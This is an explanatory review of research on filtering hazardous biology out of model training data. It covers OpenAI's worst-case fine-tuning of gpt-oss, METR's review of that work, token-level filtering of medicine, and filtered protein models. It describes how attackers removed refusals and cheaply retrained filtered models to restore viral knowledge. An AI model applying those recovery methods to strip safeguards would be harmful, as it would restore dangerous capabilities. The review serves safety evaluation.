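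OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open models, but would not substantially advance it. They say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

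OpenAI treated the models differently in its comparison. It fine-tuned gpt-oss and let it browse the web, but did neither for Kimi K2, Qwen 3 or DeepSeek R1 in its own tests. The same treatment would probably narrow or close the gap, so the study, if anything, overstates how much gpt-oss added. This supports the claim that the release made little difference on its own.

Whether gpt-oss is safe in absolute terms is a separate question. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to dangerous levels of capability. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but he did not think OpenAI's tests ruled out that it had reached the High threshold. He put the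 chance that people would later judge it to have been High at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. These are one person's guesses, but if o3 was above the threshold, a score just below o3's is not reassuring.

Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. The biology training contributed less, and having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help. An attacker could therefore get most of the improvement without teaching the model much biology. Either gpt-oss already had the knowledge the tests required, or it could find it online, as the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could find answers in a document.

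### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of the cut in biology text. OpenAI's o4-mini does about as well as gpt-oss-120b on general tests of science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology datasets. If the missing text mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology. After the team trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same mixture of data as for gpt-oss, the two models scored about the same. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", meaning it had not made gpt-oss-120b noticeably worse at the biology tests.

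This result concerns only the halved datasets, so it is evidence about thinning out biology text, which O'Brien and colleagues did not try. It does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering removed roughly half of a model's score above chance on WMDP-Bio. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether o4-mini's training text had also gone through the CBRN filters. It quite possibly had, since OpenAI used them for GPT-4o a year before. If so, both models were filtered and the comparison could not detect the filters' effect.

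The two models also differ in ways other than their biology text. The difference between their biology scores, B, is roughly

$$B_{\text{oss}} - B_{\text{o4}} = d_{\text{text}} + d_{\text{size}} + d_{\text{later}} + \text{noise}$$

where d_text is the effect of halving the datasets, d_size is the effect of differences in the size and design of the models, and d_later is the effect of differences in their later training. OpenAI found that the total was close to zero. That could mean that halving had no effect, or that it cost gpt-oss five points and later training won them back.

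Wallace and colleagues rely on the general tests to show that the other differences are small. The scores that OpenAI published for the two models support this for reasoning but not for factual knowledge:

| Test | Subject | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.0% | 93.0% |
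| SimpleQA, no browsing | Short factual questions | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| PersonQA, no browsing | Facts about people | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| HealthBench | Conversations about health | 57.6% | 50.1% |

o4-mini scores about six points higher than gpt-oss on the two tests of plain recall. OpenAI attributes the gap to size, since smaller models know less about the world. If the biology tests depended heavily on recall, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on them too, even with all its biology text. It did not, so either the biology tests depend little on recall or something in gpt-oss's later training made up the difference.

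Both explanations are plausible. Questions in ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench describe a laboratory procedure and what went wrong, and the model has to work out why. This resembles the open-book test that the *Deep Ignorance* models passed after filtering. A model that reasons well can do well using the information given, and gpt-oss reasons about as well as o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning, and a shortage of text should weaken those abilities. Their long-form and tacit-knowledge questions probably test some recall, but both models could browse the web in the long-form test, and browsing can make up for poor recall.

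Later training could also have filled gaps, because OpenAI's ordinary post-training of gpt-oss included science problems. Neither the card nor the study gives the share of biology among them, but the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that a filtered model recovers some ability from a small amount of relevant text. A model that has seen half of the usual biology should need even less. The HealthBench scores suggest some effect of this kind, because gpt-oss beat o4-mini by more than seven points despite knowing fewer facts in general. HealthBench measures how well a model advises patients and doctors, so it is at best indirect evidence about virology.

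Some people suspected that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to score highly on well-known tests. One reply to Greenblatt claimed that independent testing on private benchmarks placed it below o4-mini, which Greenblatt thought plausible. If so, the two models are less evenly matched than their general scores suggest. Such tuning is a less convincing explanation of the biology results, because TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures, and gpt-oss beat the other open models on it by a statistically significant margin even before the biology fine-tuning.

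Greenblatt looked for signs of the CBRN filter and found none. He had hoped that a filter aimed at virology would greatly lower scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it didn't appear to. He guessed that OpenAI's filtering did very little, but gave a 40% chance that it had a large effect. His uncertainty is reasonable because OpenAI has published no comparison with an unfiltered version.

Training an unfiltered copy would have been the obvious way to find out. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took almost a tenth of the computing time of the larger one, so a second version would have cost about a million dollars at the same hourly price. OpenAI assumed its attacker would have at least that much to spend.

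The comparison is still useful because OpenAI decides whether to rate a model High partly by its scores on these biology tests. By that measure, a precaution that leaves the scores unchanged has not made the model safer, even if the model knows less biology. The comparison also suggests that mildly reducing the biology text in training data is unlikely to make a strong reasoning model safer, particularly one that can search the web.

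### Whether adding biology text would help an attacker

Wallace and colleagues also suggest, with heavy hedging, that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They reason that if gpt-oss did as well as o4-mini after training on less of that text, the missing text mattered little, and adding it back should help little.

This is sound for the half of the datasets that OpenAI dropped at random, if the comparison isolates the effect of dropping them. It does not extend to the text that the CBRN filters removed. The only copy of a fact may add much more to a model than another copy of a fact it has already learned. The filters were meant to remove all hazardous material, so the text they took out should contain more facts that are missing from the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that adding back the filtered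 documents could bring further gains.

OpenAI did not test this. It fine-tuned the model with a method different from pretraining, which it chose because that method seemed the most effective way to bring out the model's abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, scores rose when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models directly on hazardous papers. The attacker OpenAI imagined could pay for far more of that training.

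If the inference also holds for the filtered documents, an attacker would gain little from them because the model could already do what they teach, and the filter would have protected nobody. If it does not hold, the filter may have removed something valuable, but the worst-case study left out a way to recover it that the study's own attacker could have used. The study therefore cannot support both the claim that filtering protects gpt-oss and the claim that OpenAI has measured the worst an attacker could do.

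### What METR checked

Before finishing the work, OpenAI asked for comments on the attack from three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The reviewers saw an early draft, descriptions of the fine-tuning data and results from an earlier attack on o4-mini, and they had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11.

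METR made 17 of the 22, and described six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. A model's score on that test therefore seemed likely to decide whether OpenAI would call the model High.

OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model, which lowered the scores. It also made the fine-tuning data more relevant to what ProtocolQA measures, which gave the attack a fairer chance. In addition, it described the assumed attacker more clearly and separated wrong answers from refusals. The reviewers' comments also led to TroubleshootingBench, a new test with unpublished procedures. This is a second test that o3 and gpt-oss both fail, so the verdict no longer depends on ProtocolQA alone.

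OpenAI rejected a proposal to give the model several attempts at each task in every test and keep the best one, because after trying this in part of the study it expected little benefit. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's recommendations, while METR's table lists eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

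The review was limited. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also did not ask METR to assess the risk from anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result, which others could then build on. OpenAI's tests would not cover such a company, which might have no harmful intent and a much larger budget.

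METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI made a serious attempt at the attack it described. None of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned the filter on the training text, so the review is not evidence about whether the filter worked.

OpenAI only partly met the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It replied that it makes such decisions by weighing test results, threat models and safeguards together. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share or explain them or describe how it had registered them. gpt-oss scored below the experts on both troubleshooting tests and above them on the long-form questions. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how close it came to being High.

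## Experiments across model sizes, in text and in proteins

OpenAI had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss for comparison, and O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models at only one size, so neither project could show whether filtering has a stronger or weaker effect on larger models. The effect could weaken because a larger model learns more from each example, and a few hazardous documents that slip past the filter might teach it a lot. But it could also strengthen, because a larger unfiltered model learns more from the hazardous text that filtering would remove. The GRAM experiments suggested that the effect grows with model size, but they measured only how well models predict text. In 2026 two other teams trained matched models at several sizes and tested them more widely, one on medical text and the other on proteins.

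### Dropping tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford University and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They chose medicine because small models can learn it, and they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. The knowledge they tried to keep out (the forget domain) includes diagnosis, treatment, physiology, immunology and virology. General biology is in the retain domain, the knowledge they wanted the models to keep.

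The filters in Anthropic's experiment and in *Deep Ignorance* drop whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford drop individual tokens. In the chess example, a token filter would cut the passages on the Sicilian Defence from the champion's biography and keep the rest of the book.

This precision matters because about 77% of the documents in their collection contained some medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. A document filter must therefore either discard a lot of harmless text or leave a lot of medical text in. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. The medical text that a document filter misses can matter, because models can learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences.

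Rathi and Radford tried two ways of dropping tokens. *Loss masking* changes the pretraining loss to

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens, but training never rewards it for predicting them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model cannot read it either. Masking keeps sentences coherent, though the model may learn something about medical words just by reading them.

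To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers varied the strictness of each filter, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

### Labelling the tokens

Labelled tokens are harder to find or generate than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They used an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Claude models wrote a description of each feature and judged whether it was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the team had 600 medical ones.

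A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

Running a nine-billion-weight model over the whole collection would have cost too much, so the team labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a cheaper classifier. It combines a small model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, because the words on either side of "virus" may determine whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues used in the second stage of their filter.

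### Reading effective compute off a scaling curve

Rathi and Radford convert prediction error into compute much as the GRAM experiments did, by working out how little training an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medicine. When they plot the unfiltered models' error against training compute C, with both axes logarithmic, the points lie roughly on a line:

$$L_b(C) \approx k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

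Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f has error L_f on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same error with compute C_b. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

When α is small, a modest rise in error means a very large slowdown. If α were 0.1, an error 1.5 times as high would mean a 58-fold slowdown, and an error 2.4 times as high would mean a slowdown of more than 6,000-fold.

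For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medicine. By this measure, the token-filtered model was as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew steadily with model size.

The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than it may appear because it is an extrapolation. The team increased the amount of text in step with model size, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of weights, and the largest model in the main series used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in that series, so the figure depends on the trend continuing below the measured range. The 30-fold figure for document filtering does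 not depend on extrapolation.

Other tests confirm that the effect is large. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models also gave far fewer correct answers to questions that people often type into search engines. The paper reports a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. When asked about botulism, a form of food poisoning, one of these models blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

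Filtering also has to start early, because it was about ten times less effective when the team began 40% of the way through training. A company that filters only the last part of its data to save effort would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

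$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With a = 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few extra errors weakened the filter considerably, and later ones mattered less. Random errors are easier to study than real ones. A real classifier may repeatedly miss the same unusual topic, which would leave a model with most of the available information about it.

A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by having it remove anything even faintly medical. This removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of ordinary text, but a large enough model can still learn ordinary subjects from what is left. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* worked similarly. However, stricter filters lowered performance on everything at a given model size, so the developer needs more compute to recover the lost performance.

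Cruder labels also worked fairly well. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. When a weak classifier labeled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger one did better than the weak one at the token level but worse at the document level. This result is useful because a company filtering text for its most capable model has no better model to label the data, whereas the original labels in this experiment came from Gemma and Claude, which were far more capable than the models being studied.

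### Relearning medicine and learning to refuse

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their error matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they did the same to models treated with RMU, the unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, recovery after document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU. Loss masking took three times as many and removal 13 times as many. Larger models of every kind recovered with a smaller share of their original training compute, but that share fell faster for RMU than for filtering.

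The small advantage of document filtering is surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found that it withstood more than ten times as much training as post-training safeguards did. The difference may come from how strict the filters were. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, while Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave their classifier the best F1 score. The teams also measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues used quiz questions, and Rathi and Radford used prediction error. If strictness is the explanation, a carefully balanced document filter may give an open-weight model little more protection than unlearning.

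Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering makes it harder to train a model to refuse requests, by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary questions no more often. Loss masking gave results close to the unfiltered model's. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

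They suggest that the model only needs to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than telling polite text from toxic text. But token-filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer may find it hard to train such a model to refuse some topics within the removed subject while discussing others.

### Medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology

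The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably too optimistic an estimate for a weapons filter, even one that labels individual tokens. Medicine is a broad subject, so filtering it out also removes much of what a model might use to work out a missing medical fact. Hazardous biology is a narrow subject surrounded by legitimate science, so a filter for it would have to leave most of medicine and general biology in place, giving the model more to reason from.

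Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier identifies medical knowledge, while developers want to remove whatever text makes a model more capable of harm, some of which may not look hazardous. They warn that scaling might be "U-shaped", with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and then less so. A sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples the filter missed, or from a few documents it finds with a search tool. Their largest model is about a quarter of the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, so the experiment cannot show whether filtering would start to become less effective, or at what size.

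They argue that even if it does come, filtering would still help a company that monitors its models. A model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would give the company's classifiers more to detect.

### Biological models without viruses

Filtering is already common in models that train on biological sequences instead of prose. Some learn from DNA and others from proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins. The models are easy to modify because developers usually publish the weights and they are much smaller than leading language models.

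The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on about nine trillion base pairs, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) reports that this weakened the model's handling of human viruses' sequences and its predictions about those viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this substantially worsened its predictions about mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions about other proteins.

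It was less clear how well these exclusions would survive an attack. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, describe filtering as the default safeguard for DNA models. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning had undone.

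*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a separate project in which their team ran a set of tests called BioRiskEval on open biological models. Scale AI, which took part, says the work shows that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. If a filter removed every relevant sequence, the model could have such knowledge only by inferring it from related sequences.

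*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that filters like Evo 2's slow down or deter adversaries but do not block them. GovAI also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models, which would make attackers' lack of fine-tuning skill less of a barrier.

### Twenty-three protein models

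Maiwald and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in October 2026. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. During training, the software hides some of a protein's amino acids and the model predicts them from the rest. Each model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

The full collection contains about 49.5 million proteins, and each filter removes everything that the next narrower one does:

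| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team trained an unfiltered model and one model per filter at each of the four smaller sizes. At 3 billion weights, it trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

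The team used three tests. One measures the error in predicting hidden amino acids, in *nats*, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the right amino acid about 10% less probability on average. Another asks the model to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and compares its ranking of n mutations with the ranking from laboratory experiments:

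$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d_i is the difference between a mutation's positions in the two rankings. A perfect match gives 1, and no relationship gives about 0. The remaining test is to identify which amino acids far apart along the chain touch when the protein folds.

The table compares the tier 1 models with unfiltered models of the same size on viral proteins.

| Weights | Rise in prediction error (nats) | Change in mutation-effect correlation | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
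|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material fall |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material fall |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The drop in mutation-effect correlation was statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's prediction error stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact precision rose slightly in the largest models.

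As in the GRAM experiments, the gap grows because the unfiltered models improve faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071, or 36% as much. The 95% interval for that percentage is wide, from 13% to 60%.

The average fall of 0.124 in mutation-effect correlation is a poor guide to the filter's effect on any particular virus, because the effect varied widely between families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in prediction error at 3 billion weights. They were also the only family whose correlation clearly fell, by 0.342 over six sets of experiments. The correlation fell by less than 0.02 in two other families with at least five sets each. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so the filter had the most to remove there.

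Removing non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, in addition to the viral proteins themselves, had more effect in larger models. At 8 million weights, it made almost no difference. At 3 billion, it added 0.086 nats to the error on viral proteins, half as much again as removing the viral proteins alone. Larger models apparently learn more about viruses from similar non-viral proteins. Larger language models might likewise learn more about hazardous biology from ordinary biology, in which case developers would need broader filters as their models grow.

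At a model size of 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but the increase in error on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. The narrower filters also had little effect on viral families that remained in the training data.

### The price of restoring the viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered models of the same size. They estimated the cost from the number of arithmetic operations F, a processor's top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, an assumed efficiency of 34%, and a price of $4 per hour for the processor, an Nvidia H100. For the most expensive recovery, the upper estimate was

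$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{19}}{0.34 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 3600} \times \$4 \approx \$79$$

This is the cost of restoring the 3-billion-weight model's ability to predict hidden amino acids in the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. The full range is 12 to 20 processor-hours, or $47 to $79. Restoring its mutation predictions took less compute, about $16 to $23 at the same hourly price.

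The team checked the models only at intervals, so each cost is a range. The table shows the results for the tier 0 models on the slowest group of proteins.

| Weights | Operations (10¹⁸) | Share of pretraining tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Below 0.04 | 0.04% or less | Below $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.08–0.12% | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.29–0.33% | $14–$15 |
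| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–$79 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes. If it kept rising as it did between the two largest sizes, restoring a model of 30 billion weights would cost roughly $250 to $1,150. This extrapolation from two points is crude, but compute would become an attacker's main expense only with a model far larger than today's typical protein models.

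The recovery was close to complete, though the recovered model still scored below the unfiltered model on some tests, by 0.136 at most. When the team trained both models further on laboratory measurements, their scores on viral mutations ended within 0.001 of each other. The recovery slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million weights.

Harmless data also helped a little. Training the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The protein models were probably learning how to rank mutations in general,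 which applies to viral proteins too, whereas encyclopedia articles on other subjects do not help a model answer virology questions.

The team trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped at 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 in the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably widen the gap. They tested only one kind of attack, and others may take fewer resources. They also could not translate a change in rank correlation into a change in the risk of someone making a dangerous virus.

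### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Both teams found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, but they disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens, and describe this as contrary to the earlier result.

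The two results may be compatible, because the teams calculated the share against different amounts of pretraining. Let R be the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery and T the number of pretraining tokens, and suppose that R grows as N^r, where N is the number of weights. Rathi and Radford increased T in proportion to N, while Maiwald and colleagues kept T fixed. The share therefore changes as

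$$\frac{R}{T} \propto N^{\,r-1} \ \text{(text)}, \qquad \frac{R}{T} \propto N^{\,r} \ \text{(proteins)}$$

If r is between 0 and 1, the share falls in the text experiments and rises in the protein experiments, even though larger models need more fine-tuning tokens in both. The protein results fit this between 150 million and 650 million weights, where r is about 0.6 to 0.9. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the ranges in the table overlap, so it is not clear that the share rose. The text and protein experiments also differ in their subjects, designs and tests, so the disagreement may have other causes.

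Developers of leading models use more training text as their models grow, so Rathi and Radford's set-up is closer to normal practice. If their result holds at larger sizes, an attacker would have to spend more money to restore the missing knowledge in a larger model, but a smaller fraction of what the developer spent.

### Why protein data is easier to find

Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding training data. They consider this reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. These databases also record which organism each protein came from, so a developer can easily filter out viral proteins without training a classifier, but the removed data is just as easy to find.

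Hazardous text has no such label, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting it to be an attacker's main obstacle. The protein study is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to restore a filtered language model, beyond the computing required. It does suggest that filtering protects a model less when the removed data is well organised and public.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They are somewhat encouraged that their models needed data from a viral family to predict that family's proteins well, and could not easily make up for it with data from other families. Withholding newly collected sequences from a dangerous family might therefore limit what open models can do with that family. However, this would not cover sequences already in public databases, and some protein models can look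 up related sequences while they work, much as the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could use a document in the prompt.

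## The measured loss of neighbouring scientific knowledge

Removing hazardous biological knowledge from a model risks removing useful knowledge too. In the protein models, filtering out viral proteins hardly changed predictions about other proteins. Text is harder to separate into hazardous and useful material, because the same page about a virus may help a hospital, a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. How much useful knowledge a language model loses depends on what the developer chooses to remove, and researchers will notice the loss only if they test the model on closely related subjects.

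### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues expected a CBRN filter to damage ordinary chemistry and biology first. They therefore tested their models on chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, as well as on mathematics, MMLU as a whole, prose and computer code. For prose and code they compared the perplexity of the filtered model, PP_f, with that of the unfiltered one, PP_u:

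$$s = 2 - \frac{\mathrm{PP}_f}{\mathrm{PP}_u}$$

An unchanged model scores 1, and a model whose perplexity is 10% higher scores 0.9.

When the team made the filter too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores suffered most. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop. The mathematics scores were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. A CBRN filter has no obvious way to improve a model's mathematics, so these swings suggest how much the other scores might vary by chance.

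O'Brien and colleagues also found small changes. On MMLU, their unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered model 44.8% and the strongly filtered model 43.2%. The paper also reports a score of 45.7% for the unfiltered model, so the fall is between 0.1 and 0.9 points for the weak filter and between 1.7 and 2.5 for the strong one. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology should not improve that skill, so the gain may come from differences between training runs or from the documents that replaced the filtered ones. The gain raised the weakly filtered model's average over four general tests above the unfiltered model's, so that average is a poor measure of lost biology knowledge.

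When Rathi and Radford used a token filter to remove medical knowledge, their 1.8-billion-parameter models also lost a little accuracy on biology questions but none on other subjects. Removing whole documents caused a larger loss in biology for the same loss in medicine.

Unlearning has done more harm in some experiments. Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy by only one point. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) reports that RMU left Zephyr worse than random guessing on virology, although the WMDP benchmark counts MMLU's virology questions as knowledge to keep. When one of the wrong options in the MMLU questions was changed, the original model generally did better, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% over all subjects. A single word from the forget domain can make an RMU model malfunction,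 which may be why the small change had such a large effect.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) compared RMU with another unlearning method, LLMU, on Zephyr and a Llama model. Nearly every combination of method, model and target data lowered scores on MMLU and on a conversation test by more than 5%. The exception was RMU on Zephyr with WMDP content as the target, the case Li and colleagues had made well known. When the target was a separate biology dataset, RMU cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU's other subjects from 64.1% to 54.6% and raised its perplexity on ordinary web text from 13.6 to 38.6. LLMU lowered the MMLU score less, to 60.7%, but raised the perplexity to 2,870.

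Localization, which confines a subject to weights that the developer can delete, has produced better results so far. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of loss on the subjects closest to biology, selective gradient masking removed more biology than filtering did. Anthropic found no general loss from GRAM's removable modules. Both results are based on how well models predict text.

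The table brings these results together.

| Method and source | What the method removed | Neighbouring subject tested | Change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter, Chen and colleagues | CBRN text | Chemistry and biology questions | No significant drop at the chosen threshold; the main loss at stricter ones | The team used the same test to choose its filter |
| Same filter | CBRN text | Mathematics | Down at some thresholds, up at others | Noisy |
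| Strong document filter, O'Brien and colleagues | Proxy knowledge in biology | All of MMLU | 44.9% to 43.2% | The unfiltered model scored 45.7% in another comparison |
| Same filter | Proxy knowledge in biology | School and college biology | Minor, by the team's description | Published as a chart; omits virology and medical genetics |
| Token filter, Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology papers | Less loss than from a document filter that removed as much medicine | One model size |
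| Same filter | Medicine | Biology questions | Slight fall | Models of 1.8 billion weights |
| RMU on Zephyr, Li and colleagues | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | All of MMLU | 58.1% to 57.1% | Virology fell much more |
| RMU on Zephyr, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* | WMDP content | Virology | Below random guessing | One small model |
| Same method | WMDP content | College biology | Nearly 30% lower after a harmless change to the questions | The original model generally improved after the change |
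| RMU on Llama, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* | A biology dataset | MMLU's other subjects | 64.1% to 54.6% | Zephyr lost less when the target was WMDP content |
| Selective gradient masking, *Beyond Data Filtering* | Biology | Subjects adjacent to biology | Less loss than from filtering for the same removal | Prediction error only |
| GRAM, Anthropic | Four sensitive domains | General text | No loss found | Prediction error only |

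Filtering does far less damage than unlearning in this table, but the rows are hard to compare because the models differ in size and ability, and only a few of the tests cover the science closest to the removed subject.

### What the tests leave out

Researchers disagree about whether virology is knowledge to keep or to remove. It counts as knowledge to keep in the WMDP benchmark and as knowledge to remove in Rathi and Radford's experiments. O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two scores, one for 53 subjects unrelated to biology and one for benign biology, covering the school and college biology subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio.

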